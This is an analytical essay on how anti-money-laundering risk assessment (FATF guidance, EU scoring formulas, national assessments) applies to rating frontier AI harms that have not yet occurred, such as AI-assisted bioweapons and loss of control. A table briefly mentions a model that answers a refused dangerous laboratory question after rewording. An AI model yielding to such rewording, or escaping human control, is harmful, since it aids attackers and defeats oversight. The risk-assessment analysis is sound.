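# Assessing AI risks that have not yet materialized: what anti-money-laundering practice offers and where it fails

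## What "not yet materialized" means in finance and in AI

Anti-money laundering (AML) is the body of laws, supervision and reporting duties meant to stop criminals from disguising the origin of illegal money. Much of the work is judging how exposed a country, an industry or a bank is to laundering, often with few or no recorded cases, and deciding what action that judgment should trigger. Developers and regulators of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now have a similar job. They rate harms such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, or the loss of human control over an AI system, before any such catastrophe has occurred. AML has a head start of more than a decade, with written methods, outside reviews and some very public failures, so it is a reasonable source of lessons. How well those lessons fit depends first on what "not yet materialized"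 means, which differs between the two fields.

### Money laundering and who must assess it

Suppose a drug dealer holds a large sum in cash. Depositing it all at once would raise suspicion, so the dealer pays several people ("money mules") to deposit small amounts in their own accounts. The mules then transfer the money to a shell company with no real business and label each transfer a payment for services. The company can now show a tax inspector what looks like ordinary revenue. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) uses a similar scheme to illustrate that real cases rarely follow the textbook stages. Here, getting the cash into the financial system ("placement") and moving it around to obscure its source ("layering") happen together. UNODC estimates that money laundered each year amounts to 2 to 5 percent of global GDP, but acknowledges that the secrecy of laundering makes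 any total hard to estimate.

The global standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris that began in 1989 as a G7 initiative. It has about 40 members, and nine regional bodies extend its standards to much of the rest of the world. The FATF issues Recommendations, which countries write into their own law. The current set dates from FATF (2012), and its first Recommendation requires every country to "identify, assess and understand" its laundering risks and to act in proportion to them. Under this risk-based approach, countries apply stronger measures where the risk is higher and lighter ones where it is lower. The Council of Europe's *Assessment of ML/FT risks* explains that the 2004 Recommendations already applied the approach to private firms and their supervisors, while governments needed to understand risk mainly to set national priorities.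 Since 2012, a country's own assessment has been the basis for its other measures. Most people call the result a national risk assessment (NRA), although, according to FATF's *Money Laundering National Risk Assessment Toolkit*, the standards do not strictly require an NRA or any particular format.

In February 2025 FATF changed its first Recommendation so that countries must allow and encourage simplified measures where risk is lower, partly because some 1.4 billion people still have no bank account (FATF, 2025). Rating an unobserved risk "high, to be safe" does harm of its own, because heavy checks keep harmless customers out.

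British law requires government, supervisors and firms each to assess risk. Under the *Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds* regulations (2017), the Treasury and the Home Office must assess the risks to the whole country, keep the assessment up to date and lay a report before Parliament. Each supervisor (the authority that oversees an industry) must take that report into account when it assesses its own industry. It must also write a risk profile of every firm there, or of a cluster of similar firms, and allow for the chance that firms will mishandle their risks. Firms must examine their own customers, countries of operation, products, transactions and delivery channels, and hand over the result on request, so no firm is the sole judge of its own risk. Supervisors must also revisit their profiles when new risks emerge, so they are not allowed to wait for a first conviction.

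### Threat, vulnerability, consequence

AML risk assessors share a small vocabulary, most of which applies fairly easily to AI. In FATF's *Money Laundering National Risk Assessment Guidance* (2025), risk occurs when a threat exploits a vulnerability and produces a consequence. Two other terms distinguish the risk before protections are applied from the risk that remains afterward.

| Term | Meaning | Example in finance | Example in AI |
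|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A person, group or activity with the potential to cause harm | The dealer and the mules | Someone who wants to make a pathogen and turns to a model for help |
| Vulnerability | A feature or weakness that a threat can exploit | A bank opens accounts for companies without finding out who owns them | A model refuses a dangerous laboratory question but answers it after the user rewords it |
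| Consequence | The harm that follows if the threat succeeds | The drug trade keeps its profits and expands | An outbreak of disease |
| Inherent risk | The level of risk before counting any protective measures | A bank's exposure from heavy cash business and many foreign transfers | What a model could add to an attack if it refused nothing and nobody monitored its use |
| Residual risk | The level of risk left after counting protective measures | Laundering that gets past the bank's checks | Help that an attacker can still extract despite refusals, monitoring and account bans |

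As FATF notes, residual risk can never exceed inherent risk. The two are equal when the protective measures achieve nothing. Biological AI tools, which are specialized models for tasks such as designing proteins, come close to that limit. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of an international survey of the evidence, counts 375 such tools, of which only 3 percent had any safeguards. For the other 97 percent, residual risk equals inherent risk unless someone other than the developer reduces it, as a laboratory supplier might by refusing an order. The World Bank handbook *Preventing Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing, Second Edition* describes a common procedure in which a bank assesses inherent risk, then the adequacy of its controls, and adds controls if the remaining risk is more than it is willing to accept.

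FATF lets countries treat the quality of their controls as part of vulnerability or assess it separately. Either approach works, but an assessor who does both counts the same weak control twice.

The terms "threat" and "vulnerability" fit less well when the feared harm is loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot regain control. Investigators can study a launderer separately from the bank the launderer uses. With loss of control, the model is both the source of the danger and the thing with the weakness, so an assessor has to look for threat and vulnerability in the same system.

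### How AI developers rate harms in advance

Several leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published frontier safety frameworks ahead of an international summit in Paris in February 2025. A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), describes them as voluntary commitments that filled a gap in regulation. Broadly, a company picks a severe harm, sets a capability threshold (a level of ability at which it has promised stronger safeguards) and tests new models against it. It can do this before any attack or accident has happened. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several companies released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This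 is a much weaker condition than evidence of harm. The AAP piece is the press release for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts. The report left open how much such abilities raise the danger in practice, because making a biological weapon involves obstacles that a model's advice does not remove, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes.

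The commentary in AI Frontiers criticized developers for building their practices in isolation and sometimes adopting safeguards out of proportion to the risk. It identified four traits of AI risk: it changes fast, usually involves an adversary, is broad, and harms society. For each trait, it recommended a different field to learn from. AML is not on its list, which is a little surprising, because money laundering has two of the four traits. Launderers adapt to the controls they meet, and the bank that lets the money through seldom suffers most. According to FATF, most of the damage in international cases may fall on the country where the original crime took place. The comparison is weaker on speed, because a new AI model every few months can make an earlier risk calculation obsolete, and few banks change that quickly.

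### Three meanings of "no incidents"

An official who reports that a risk has produced no incidents could be describing any of three situations. This section gives each its own name because they call for different reasoning. The names are not FATF terms or standard terms in AI safety.

**Undetected risk** is harm that may already be happening here but that nobody has found. This is normal in AML. FATF cautions that detected cases are only a portion of the real volume of crime, and that reporting habits distort even that portion, because victims tend to report robberies while human trafficking goes under-reported. UN News' *New UN report says criminals may have laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009* (2011) attributes about a fifth of that year's total to the drug trade. The CND Blog's *CND Thematic Discussions Session 4* (2023) records a senior UNODC official telling a UN drugs meeting that year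 that, on existing estimates, authorities confiscate less than 1 percent of criminal proceeds.

Confiscation comes at the end of a long legal process, so investigators probably notice more than 1 percent of schemes. Still, the figure helps show how little finding no cases may prove. Suppose each laundering scheme in an industry has a 1 percent chance of being detected, independently of the others. If 100 schemes are running, the chance that the authorities find none of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. That chance falls below 5 percent only when there are roughly 300 schemes, or about 30 if the detection rate is 10 percent. Zero detected cases can therefore mean that an industry has few schemes or many, and an assessor cannot tell which without some idea of the detection rate.

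**Risk seen only elsewhere** is harm recorded in other places or sectors but not in the one under assessment. For example, a country's first cryptocurrency exchanges may have just opened. Its courts have not convicted anyone of laundering money through them, but foreign courts have convicted people of laundering through exchanges abroad. Officials can study the foreign cases and check whether the local exchanges have the features those launderers used. FATF encourages this use of foreign cases. It also warns that stricter rules in one sector may push launderers into another, so a sector with no recorded laundering may be next. It advises skepticism toward claims that a service "does not exist" in a country that bans it, since customers can often reach one hosted offshore.

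Foreign cases show that a method works, but they are much weaker evidence of how often criminals will use it in the country assessing its risk. That depends on local crime, local controls and the size of the market. Foreign cases sometimes also show that the harm has already reached the country. FATF suggests that repeated requests from a foreign police force for information about one type of crime may point to a domestic threat that the authorities had missed.

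**Unprecedented risk** is the risk of a harm that nobody has recorded anywhere. The gravest AI risks are of this kind. No country has recorded a mass-casualty attack that an AI model made possible, or an AI system that permanently escaped human control.

In one respect, the empty record is better evidence in AI than in AML. An attack that killed thousands of people would hardly escape notice, so its absence from the record almost certainly means that it has not happened. But the record is poor evidence about next year. If every year carries the same unknown chance of catastrophe, three years without one rule out only annual chances above about 63 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. At that annual chance, the probability of getting through one year safely is 37 percent, and of getting through all three about 5 percent. Nobody was seriously proposing a figure that high. The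 years also differ, since the models in use change. The early steps toward a disaster can also stay hidden. If a user has obtained dangerous laboratory advice but not yet acted on it, there is no victim to report it.

The division between the two fields has exceptions. AAP reports that criminals already use AI deepfakes for fraud, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary, *International AI safety report 2026*, lists cyberattacks among the malicious uses already causing harm. A regulator with no recorded cases of deepfake fraud can therefore reason much as a bank supervisor with no laundering cases does. AML officials sometimes meet a payment technology so new that nobody has yet caught a criminal using it, but only the channel is new. They already know that criminals want to hide money, and they have a long record of the methods criminals use.

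Loss of control has no comparable history. According to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, the international survey of February 2026 found that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities that loss-of-control scenarios require, though they were improving in areas relevant to autonomous operation. In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gave loss-of-control risk assessment its own heading among the research priorities, which suggests that specialists do not consider the method settled.

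Policymakers face the "evidence dilemma" described in the survey: they must either act before the evidence is complete or wait for evidence that may come too late. AML officials face a milder version. They can base their ratings on a partial record at home or a fuller one abroad, and check them against later cases. For an unprecedented harm, assessors have neither record, and the first case that could correct their ratings may be the catastrophe itself. Which steps of the AML method still produce a credible rating under those conditions, and how much should a developer or a government rely on that rating when making decisions?

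## How a national money laundering assessment produces a rating

In its November 2024 guidance, updated in August 2025, FATF divides a national risk assessment into steps. Officials scan the country's situation, analyze threats and then vulnerabilities, combine the two into a level of risk, check the result for consistency, and consider risks that may emerge. FATF drew the steps from the experience of more than 90 countries and expects each country to adapt them.

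Assessors can carry out much of the procedure without any recorded cases. Missing cases weaken the threat analysis most, and how much this distorts the final rating depends on how the assessors combine threat with vulnerability.

### The environmental scan

The team begins the scan with a rough overall judgment of whether the country's laundering risk is higher or lower than that of other countries. It bases this judgment on a quick look at the available data, the crime situation and credible outside sources, along with its own professional intuition. The team makes this first guess so that it has something to test at the end.

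Next, the team lists the threats and vulnerabilities that seem relevant. Ideas come from the police, academics, industry, foreign assessments and the financial intelligence unit, the national office that receives the suspicious activity reports firms must file when they suspect that money is criminal. FATF wants no topic to be off limits, and listing a risk does not indicate how serious it is, so the team can easily include a harm that nobody has seen yet. For its 2020 assessment, Brazil started with 62 known laundering methods and asked institutions to add methods that nobody had formally identified but that they considered possible and relevant.

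The data are often poor. Of the countries that answered FATF's questionnaires, 80 percent reported some difficulty collecting data, and new technologies and informal businesses were among the hardest subjects. FATF warns against treating such gaps as evidence of low risk. An industry may have filed no suspicious activity reports because it started reporting only recently or does not understand its duties. A lack of data can even be a reason to suspect higher risk if it comes from weak controls.

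Officials fill some of the gaps by asking people. Montserrat, a Caribbean territory that lacked robust data collection, sent questionnaires to public officials and firms, and had to persuade members of its small community that their answers would stay confidential. The United Kingdom sends its questionnaires through industry bodies instead of supervisors, so that firms can answer honestly without fear of an inspection. Questionnaires work for undetected risk because somebody has probably seen signs of it, but they can collect only opinions about a harm that has no precedent.

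### Rating the threats

A threat analysis covers the crimes that produce illegal money and the people who commit them. Assessors look at recorded offenses, investigations, prosecutions, convictions, confiscations and suspicious activity reports, and try to estimate how much money each type of crime generates. The money per case matters as well as the number of cases, so theft is not necessarily the main laundering threat, even though most countries record more thefts than any other crime. Assessors also consider the criminals' skills, resources and contacts. FATF suggests that where criminals are becoming more proficient, officials should look harder for undetected networks.

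Assessors then turn all this into a number. FATF suggests a range of 1 to 10, with a written description of each level that covers how likely the threat is to lead to laundering, on what scale, and with what consequences. Countries may choose the number by statistically analyzing past events, surveying experts, or adopting the conclusions of a workshop. FATF does not rank these methods. When there are no past events to analyze, countries can use only the survey or the workshop, so the number is based on opinion.

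The ratings are also relative. A threat rated 8 is more pressing than one rated 5 in the same country, which is enough to decide where to send investigators. But the ratings do not measure how much laundering is going on, and one country's 8 may not match another's. This makes them a poor basis for an escalation threshold, a condition fixed in advance that triggers stricter measures. A rule to "act at 8" does not set a fixed level of risk if an 8 only means that a threat ranked near the top of this year's list.

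FATF asks assessors to record why they chose each rating, and this may be the most useful part of the procedure for risks that have not yet produced cases. Korea's national assessment, for example, rated cash a high-risk vulnerability because it is anonymous and because a review of laundering cases found it to be the most common instrument. The government responded by lowering the amount at which firms must report a cash transaction, a remedy that the rating alone would not have suggested. The World Bank's *National Risk Assessment Tool Guidance Manual* also tells teams to support every finding with documented evidence. When the evidence is thin, a written reason at least lets later readers tell whether a rating rests on facts or caution.

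Consequences are the hardest element to score, and countries handle them differently. Italy includes them in its threat analysis, using the sums involved, the legal penalty for the crime (as a measure of how seriously society takes it) and the number of reports. The number of reports adds nothing to the score for a harm that nobody has reported. Sweden first rates threat and vulnerability for each industry on a four-grade matrix. It then considers the industry's size, its importance to the financial system and public trust to rate the risk to society separately. Firms use the industry rating to decide how carefully to check customers, while lawmakers use the societal one. Other countries barely score consequences. FATF's *National Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing Risk Assessment* (2013), the predecessor of the current guidance, accepted that countries might focus on threat and vulnerability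 because consequences are so hard to estimate.

### Rating the vulnerabilities

A lack of cases is less of an obstacle to assessing vulnerability, because officials can inspect it directly. At the national level, they review the laws, the resources and skills of the authorities, the size of the cash economy and the kinds of companies that people can set up. Within an industry, they look for features that attract launderers, such as heavy use of cash, transfers abroad and ways to hide ownership. FATF advises assessors to judge an industry's compliance from supervisors' findings rather than from what firms report about themselves. It also wants them to count unlicensed operators, whom legitimate competitors can often identify.

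This analysis also requires judgment, and the officials doing it have a conflict of interest because they are rating the quality of their own government's laws, police and courts. FATF calls for candor "without regard to political implications" and names corruption in law enforcement as an example of a weakness to acknowledge, but it can't make anyone follow that advice. Like the threat analysis, this one ends with a rating for each item, perhaps again from 1 to 10, and a written reason.

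The World Bank offers countries a free spreadsheet tool for this work. According to FATF's *Annex C*, which compares three such tools, experts choose the threat ratings themselves, with supporting information. The vulnerability ratings also depend on judgment, because the spreadsheet calculates them from assessments that people enter. It uses built-in weights and conditions, which a country may change if it can justify doing so. A matrix then combines the threat and vulnerability ratings.

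### One figure for many industries

Once a country has rated the vulnerability of banks, insurers, lawyers and other industries separately, it may want a single figure for all of them. The World Bank tool has two ways to produce one. By default, the country gives each industry a weight from 1 to 10 for its importance to the economy, based on measures such as assets, turnover and number of clients, and takes a weighted average of the ratings. The alternative is to average the ratings of only the most vulnerable fifth of industries. The World Bank calls this the "open door" approach, after a house with every entrance locked except one.

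The following invented country has five industries, so the most vulnerable fifth is a single industry.

| Industry | Economic weight | Vulnerability | Weight × vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Insurers | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Real estate agents | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Lawyers | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 23 | | 77 |

The weighted average is 77 divided by 23, or about 3.3 out of 10, which looks reassuring. The open-door figure is 9.

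The choice of method also affects which repairs improve the rating most. If the government lowers the exchanges' score from 9 to 5, the weighted average drops only to 3.2, while the open-door figure falls to 5. If it puts the same effort into the banks and lowers their score from 3 to 1, the weighted average falls to 2.5, but the open-door figure stays at 9.

Which figure is right depends on how easily criminals can move between industries. A launderer who can choose any industry will pick the exchanges, and the strength of the banks is then irrelevant. But a tiny industry can't absorb the proceeds of a whole country's drug trade without someone noticing, so a rating of 9 for the entire country is too high. The weighted average tends to understate new risks, because a new industry is usually small and gets a low weight just when its controls are least mature. The World Bank also lets countries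 report both figures as a range. Here that would be 3.3 to 9, which is honest but too wide to be much help to a minister. Frontier AI has a similar problem, because an attacker who can choose among several models, like a launderer who can choose among industries, needs only the one with the weakest safeguards.

### Inherent risk, residual risk and validation

After rating threats and vulnerabilities, the assessors consider how the two interact. FATF has no preferred formula and mentions matrices, heat maps and statistical methods. It concedes that this exercise often changes no ratings, so a vulnerability rated 7 out of 10 will generally stay at 7. The exercise is supposed to give assessors a more detailed understanding of which criminals could use which weakness. At this stage the rating describes inherent risk.

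The assessors calculate residual risk by subtracting whatever the country's laws, supervision and reporting systems achieve. A recently opened register of company owners may have little effect for several years, so an assessor who treats it as fully effective from the first day will rate residual risk too low. The World Bank's main tool has no separate step for this. It counts controls as part of vulnerability, so its result is already residual risk.

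In Hong Kong, stakeholders discuss the initial ratings and the reasons for them in workshops until they agree. The authorities then account for protective measures and plot threat against vulnerability on a heat map, and a steering committee reviews and approves the final rating. FATF commends this as a way to reach a rating that everyone accepts. Agencies are more likely to act on a rating they accept, but their agreement does not make it accurate. A group that needs consensus may settle on the middle of the scale even when one member has good reason for alarm.

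During validation, the team compares its ratings with its first guess. If it initially called the country low-risk but then rated most of the threats 8 or higher, one of those judgments must be wrong, and FATF tells the team to find out which. The same check applies within industries. If the team rates most kinds of bank as highly vulnerable, it should not rate banking as a whole as safe.

This check catches muddled reasoning, but it doesn't compare the ratings with anything outside the exercise. If the same officials made the first guess and the detailed ratings, they may have made the same mistake in both, and the assessment will still look coherent. A somewhat stronger check, which FATF also recommends, is to compare the government's ratings with industries' own risk assessments and investigate any differences.

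### Adding or multiplying

FATF does not prescribe a formula, so the European Commission, the EU's executive body, had to choose one for its own assessment of laundering and terrorist financing across the EU. The Commission's *Methodology for assessing money laundering and terrorist financing risks* (2015) applies to both known and emerging risks, "whether the risk materialised or not." For each industry, experts describe how criminals could exploit it and score the threat from 1 ("lowly significant") to 4 ("very significant"). They score vulnerability on the same scale, and the Commission has the final say.

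The threat score has two components, intent and capability. Intent covers recorded attempts, successful or not, and how attractive the method looks to criminals. Capability covers how easy, accessible and affordable the method is. Only the recorded attempts require past cases, so an assessor can evaluate much of a threat that has never materialized. The vulnerability score depends mainly on whether safeguards exist and work.

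The Commission assumes that consequences are always high instead of scoring them, because they are so hard to measure. This is tolerable when every risk on the list is a form of laundering or terrorist financing. It would be a poor assumption for AI, where harms range from petty fraud to mass death and severity is a major difference between risks.

The final score gives threat a weight of 40 percent and vulnerability 60 percent:

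risk = 0.4 × threat + 0.6 × vulnerability

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2022), which contains the detailed analysis for the third edition of the assessment, uses the same weights. Scores up to 1.5 count as low, 1.6 to 2.5 as medium, 2.6 to 3.5 as high, and higher scores as very high. An industry with the lowest threat score (1) and the highest vulnerability score (4) therefore gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8, which is rated "high" even though the experts found little sign of a threat.

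The obvious alternative to the EU rule is to multiply threat by vulnerability. The International Monetary Fund's tool multiplies different quantities, the likelihood of successful laundering and its consequences. The table compares the EU rule with the square root of threat times vulnerability. The square root keeps the result on a scale of 1 to 4, so the EU's bands can apply to both.

| Threat | Vulnerability | EU score | Product (maximum 16) | Square root of product |
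|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.8, high | 4 | 2.0, medium |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0, medium | 4 | 2.0, medium |
| 4 | 1 | 2.2, medium | 4 | 2.0, medium |
| 4 | 2 | 2.8, high | 8 | 2.8, high |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0, very high | 16 | 4.0, very high |

Under multiplication, the highly vulnerable industry with little evidence of threat gets only a quarter of the maximum product. Its rating falls from high to medium, and its score ties with that of an industry that is moderate on both counts. Suppose the experts scored the threat as 1 only because nobody had been caught, and the true figure was 4. The product should then have been 16 instead of 4. The EU score should have been 4.0 instead of 2.8, which is a smaller error, and the EU method would already have rated the industry "high".

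There is still a good argument for multiplying. If criminals attempt 1,000 schemes a year and 10 percent succeed, 100 succeed, and if they attempt none, none succeed, however weak the controls are. Under the EU rule, an industry with a vulnerability of 4 never scores below 2.8, even if criminals have no interest in it, so its customers may face needless checks.

But that argument applies to real quantities, and scores from 1 to 4 are only ranks. Nobody has established that a "very significant" threat is four times as large as a "lowly significant" one. If each step stood for, say, a tenfold increase, then adding the scores would be the correct way to multiply the quantities behind them, as with logarithms. The Commission does not define its steps that way, so neither rule has a firm mathematical basis. The choice is better understood as one between the risk of overrating a vulnerable industry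 that criminals are ignoring and the risk of underrating one they are using unnoticed.

The Commission gives vulnerability the larger weight because it expects weak safeguards to attract criminals and so raise the threat over time. This makes the score partly a forecast, which suits a risk that has not yet materialized. It also involves some double counting, because the experts have already considered safeguards when judging how attractive a method looks. A similar overlap occurred in 2022, when the Commission rated the schemes through which EU countries grant citizenship or residence to investors. It gave them the maximum of 4 for both laundering threat and laundering vulnerability, but based the vulnerability score partly on laundering cases that the authorities had already detected, which are evidence of threat.

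The table also contains two industries that both score 2.8 under the EU rule. One is unprotected but apparently attracts little money laundering, while the other has fairly good safeguards but launderers target it heavily. They need different remedies, and a supervisor can't tell from the score alone which is which. The Commission cautions readers not to consider the ratings apart from the written description of each risk.

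The scores also don't simply follow the number of detected cases. EU customs officers used to find about 13,000 cases a year of travelers failing to declare cash properly at the external border. In 2020, when the pandemic cut travel, they found almost 9,000. The Commission kept its score for cash couriers at 4.00 in its 2017, 2019 and 2022 editions, which seems right, since the drop came from fewer journeys, not better controls.

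### A common method for individual firms

The EU is also developing a common method for scoring individual firms, which is one purpose of its new Authority for Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism (AMLA). Agence Europe's *AMLA will directly supervise forty of EU's most complex and risky financial* reports that AMLA will directly supervise 40 high-risk financial institutions from 2028. To choose them, supervisors across the EU will for the first time assess firms by the same method.

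That method was still a draft at the end of 2025. On October 30, the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) sent the Commission its advice, including draft technical standards on how national supervisors should assess each firm's inherent and residual risk. A companion draft covers how AMLA will select the firms it supervises itself. AMLA announced on December 18 that the draft standards specify which data points and criteria supervisors must use. According to Malta's financial intelligence unit, the FIAU, AMLA still has to send final versions to the Commission, which must adopt them before they appear in the EU's Official Journal. *Revised Supranational Risk Assessment*, a page from the FIAU, carries a headline about a draft EBA reporting framework for an "eligibility data collection" in 2027, presumably to establish which firms qualify for AMLA's supervision.

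Choosing 40 firms from the whole EU requires scores that mean the same thing in Malta and in Sweden, which FATF's relative ratings do not provide. Requiring all supervisors to collect the same data points probably makes them less flexible, and they may be slower to notice a laundering method that none of those data points captures.

### Horizon scanning

In FATF's last step, horizon scanning, assessors systematically examine where known risks are heading and what new ones might emerge, including from new products, new criminal groups and the side effects of the government's own measures. FATF accepts that an emerging risk may not yet be critical enough for the main analysis, but says countries should still document it and its present effect so that the next assessment or a separate study can examine it.

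Australia's national assessment of 2024 labeled every type of crime and every industry or channel as increasing, emerging, stable or decreasing over the next three years. It forecast that the threat from scams would increase, because criminals were using technology, including AI, to reach more victims, for example with faked phone numbers and websites. Scams were already common, so the assessors could project an existing trend. Labeling something "emerging" when it has hardly happened requires other evidence, such as signs that the necessary tools are getting cheaper.

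Denmark's 2018 national assessment went further beyond the country's own record. Its section on future crime trends identified four activities, all forms of cybercrime, and rated one of them, hacking and espionage, as high risk. The most common methods were ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and attacks that knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. At the time, Denmark had experienced only attacks involving identity theft or blackmail. The assessors drew on national statistics about the population and economy, international data on digital payments and banks, and information about encryption from Europol, the EU's police agency. They concluded that more sophisticated technology could endanger lives and play a growing part in economic crime.

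So a country can give a future risk a high rating based on trends and information from abroad. Denmark's risk was still much easier to assess than a catastrophe caused by AI, because hackers were already active and the assessors were extending a known threat to worse outcomes.

Leaving an emerging risk outside the main analysis keeps speculation from crowding out crimes that are happening now, and it lets officials record a concern that they can't yet support with much evidence. But the risk may then stay outside. FATF asks countries to keep testing their forecasts when they expect a risk to become critical, but each country decides what evidence would move that risk into the main analysis. The next edition may be years away, and a risk can first appear in it with the highest possible score. Privately owned cash machines were absent from the EU's 2017 table, and in 2019 they scored 4.00,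 the maximum, for both laundering and terrorist financing.

In its toolkit of August 2025, FATF encourages countries to mark the areas where they know of a risk but have little information about its scope or frequency. It considers "not enough data to assess this accurately" a useful conclusion, because it can lead to better data collection or a dedicated study. A scale from 1 to 10 has no place for that conclusion, so an assessor who lacks data still has to enter a number. Unless the written reason is kept with the score, readers can't tell whether a 3 means that the assessor looked hard and found little or didn't know.

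## Terrorist and weapons financing where no cases are known

A country that has never found a case of terrorist financing (raising, moving, storing or using money or other assets for terrorists) must still rate the risk. FATF's *Terrorist Financing Risk Assessment Guidance* (2019), which draws on the experience of more than 35 jurisdictions, has a short passage for such countries. The passage's main point is that a lack of known cases does not necessarily mean a low risk. FATF's *Guidance on Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment and Mitigation* (2021) makes the same point about proliferation financing (broadly, money for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons). These passages are the closest AML comes to advice on rating a harm with no known local cases.

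### Why an empty record proves little

Terrorist financing is often harder to spot than laundering. Investigators can trace laundered money forward from the crime that produced it, but a terrorist's money may be wages, a loan or a donation. In 2016 Malaysian authorities asked 20 financial institutions to review the accounts of people on the country's terrorism list for the two years before each person was listed. Together with a review of money transfers, this showed that the most common source of funds was the person's own legitimate money.

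The sums can also be tiny. FATF gives the examples of renting a car and buying a kitchen knife, neither of which would make a bank suspicious. Controls designed for laundering can direct attention away from terrorist financing. Assessors tend to treat prepaid cards with low limits as a minor laundering risk, but terrorist financiers have used them.

A country can also be exposed to terrorist financing without having any terrorists of its own. Donors there may send money to a group abroad, either knowingly or because someone has deceived them about where it is going. Money may also pass through on its way between two other countries. Without an attack at home to prompt an investigation, the police might never look, which makes this undetected risk in the terms used earlier.

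People who finance weapons programs deliberately spread their business across countries. North Korea's state-owned Foreign Trade Bank, for example, ran disguised branches in several countries while under sanctions. Its offices abroad set up and staffed front companies, which moved money through the American financial system to buy components for weapons programs. In June 2020 American authorities seized millions of dollars from accounts in the names of such companies, which operated in Asia, the Middle East and Europe. Authorities in a country that hosted one of these companies might have seen only a small trading firm.

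### What can stand in for cases

FATF's two main suggestions are to build scenarios and to hold structured discussions with people who do operational work in the country or region. To build a scenario, officials take a method that terrorists have used elsewhere and ask how credible it would be in their own country. A sham charity that sends donations to a conflict zone, for example, needs donors who are sympathetic or easy to deceive, a way to register without revealing who runs it, and a payment channel that nobody monitors. Officials can check for each of these even when no local case is known.

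This produces a reasoned view of whether something could happen, but not how often. It covers only methods that a participant has heard of or can imagine. Bringing in experts from neighboring countries helps more with identifying other methods than with estimating frequency.

Argentina had little evidence of terrorist financing at home but much more information about it abroad, so its officials developed an "overall likelihood" that combines a score for local incidence with one for global prominence. The global score is meant to catch risks that local authorities have missed or that are only now emerging. In an invented example where both scores run from 1 to 4 and have equal weight, a financing method with no local cases but many foreign ones would score 2.5 instead of 1.

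That correction makes sense for a risk seen only elsewhere, although a method that is common near a war zone may be implausible in Buenos Aires. It does not help with an unprecedented risk. An attack with a pathogen that an AI model helped to design would get the lowest score on both counts, so the formula would return a 1 no matter how dangerous the models had become.

Officials can also measure how exposed the country is to such financing, although this does not establish whether any has taken place. FATF recommends measuring exposure especially for financial and trade centers, where there may be little terrorism but a lot of foreign money. Officials can look at bank deposits, wire transfers and cash withdrawals that link the country to conflict zones. They can also compare the exports one country reports with the imports its trading partner reports, since a gap may mean that someone falsified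 the paperwork. In April 2018, Monaco held a two-day workshop with eight other financial centers to work out which data would reveal such links.

Australia went further and searched its existing records for activity nobody had reported. Its financial intelligence unit matched immigration data against border declarations and reports of cash transactions of A$10,000 or more. The comparison identified people who had entered the country and deposited a large sum without declaring the cash. The unit also learned that the declarations were little help with terrorist financing, because the main risks were self-funding and small amounts.

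### Presuming that the consequences are severe

FATF accepts that countries can't calculate the consequences of terrorist financing precisely. It suggests that they start by presuming the consequences to be severe, "whether domestic or elsewhere," and then ask whether anything should change that view. The European Commission, by contrast, assumes high consequences in every case. Counting harm elsewhere matters for a country that money only passes through, because the country might suffer no harm itself and its officials could otherwise score the consequences as close to nothing.

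The presumption is most useful when nobody knows the likelihood. Suppose officials believe there is between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 20 chance that money from their country will help pay for an attack in a given year, and that such an attack would kill 50 people. The expected number of deaths is then between 0.05 and 2.5 a year. That range is too wide to rank this risk against others, but it lets officials make some decisions they could not make without an assumption about severity. A two-day training exercise for police and prosecutors is probably worth the cost even at the bottom of the range. Strict identity checks on every small transfer, which could cut poor families off from relatives abroad, might be justified only near the top.

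If every type of terrorist financing counts as severe, the consequence score no longer distinguishes one risk from another. The ranking then depends on likelihood, which officials know least about. Argentina addresses this by scoring "marginal harm," the harm beyond the deaths and injuries that all terrorism threatens. It includes social, environmental, economic and institutional damage. The officials left out the amount of money involved because recent attacks had shown that cheap plots can do as much damage as expensive ones.

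FATF takes a similar view of proliferation financing. It considers the ultimate harm, the use or threatened use of a weapon of mass destruction, closer to the loss of life from terrorism than to the damage from money laundering.

### Vanuatu and Papua New Guinea

FATF's two examples of countries without cases are Pacific neighbors that carried out assessments in 2017. Vanuatu had been evaluated in 2015 by the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG), the regional body that checks countries against FATF's standards. According to FATF's *Vanuatu's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing*, the evaluation found that the country lacked a consistent and informed understanding of its risks.

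Two years later, Vanuatu's own assessors found no evidence that terrorist money had come from or passed through the country's domestic or offshore financial sector. They stayed watchful anyway, because Vanuatu is an offshore financial center where foreigners can create companies and other legal structures, and terrorist financiers could use these to hide and move funds.

Papua New Guinea's result is more confusing. The Bank of Papua New Guinea's *Money Laundering and Financing of Terrorism National Risk Assessment* (2017) rates the likelihood of terrorist financing as low. Officials had found no communities likely to support terrorists and no sign of money flowing to terrorism inside the country, though they warned that this "could change rapidly." But one passage of the summary describes the risk of terrorist financing in and through the country as high, because it lies between high-risk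 countries, its financial system gets little scrutiny, and money can cross its borders almost unhindered.

Both descriptions can be right, since one concerns threat and the other mostly concerns vulnerability. But readers tend to remember only one word, and an official who remembers "low" will not budget for the problem described as "high". FATF presented Papua New Guinea in 2019 as an example of managing low risk, and later evaluators also recorded the rating as low.

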